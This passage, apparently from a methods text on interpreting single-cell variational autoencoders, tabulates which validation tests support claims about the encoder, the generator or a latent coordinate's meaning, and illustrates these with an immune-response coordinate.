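| Test | Claim about the encoder | Claim about the generator | Claim about a coordinate's meaning |
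|---|---|---|---|
| Masking input features | these features move the embedding, at least when masked | none | none |
| Replacing coordinates | none | the output depends on these coordinates | none |
| Randomising weights | the map depends on the encoder's weights | the same, for a map of the generator | none |
| Synthetic data | the method recovers known encoder weights | the method recovers known loadings | the model can find known factors in simulated data |
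| Known markers or a supervised model | weak support | weak support | the proposed name is plausible |
| Changing a suspected feature | the feature has the predicted effect | only if the researcher also checks the output | a proposed name may turn out to be wrong |

Some checks compare two explanations of the same network, such as siVAE's loadings and DeepLIFT's scores for its decoder. Such a check supports a claim about the network only to the extent that one of the explanations is already trustworthy.

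A claim about what a coordinate means needs evidence from the encoder, the generator, and new data. A biologist who thinks that coordinate 7 represents an immune response can predict that μ_7 will rise when cells are stimulated, and test this on new cells. She can then raise z_7 in the embeddings of unstimulated cells and check whether the generator increases the expression of immune genes and leaves other genes mostly unchanged. If a matching coordinate passes both checks in several training runs, the interpretation no longer depends on one model or on a list of familiar genes.
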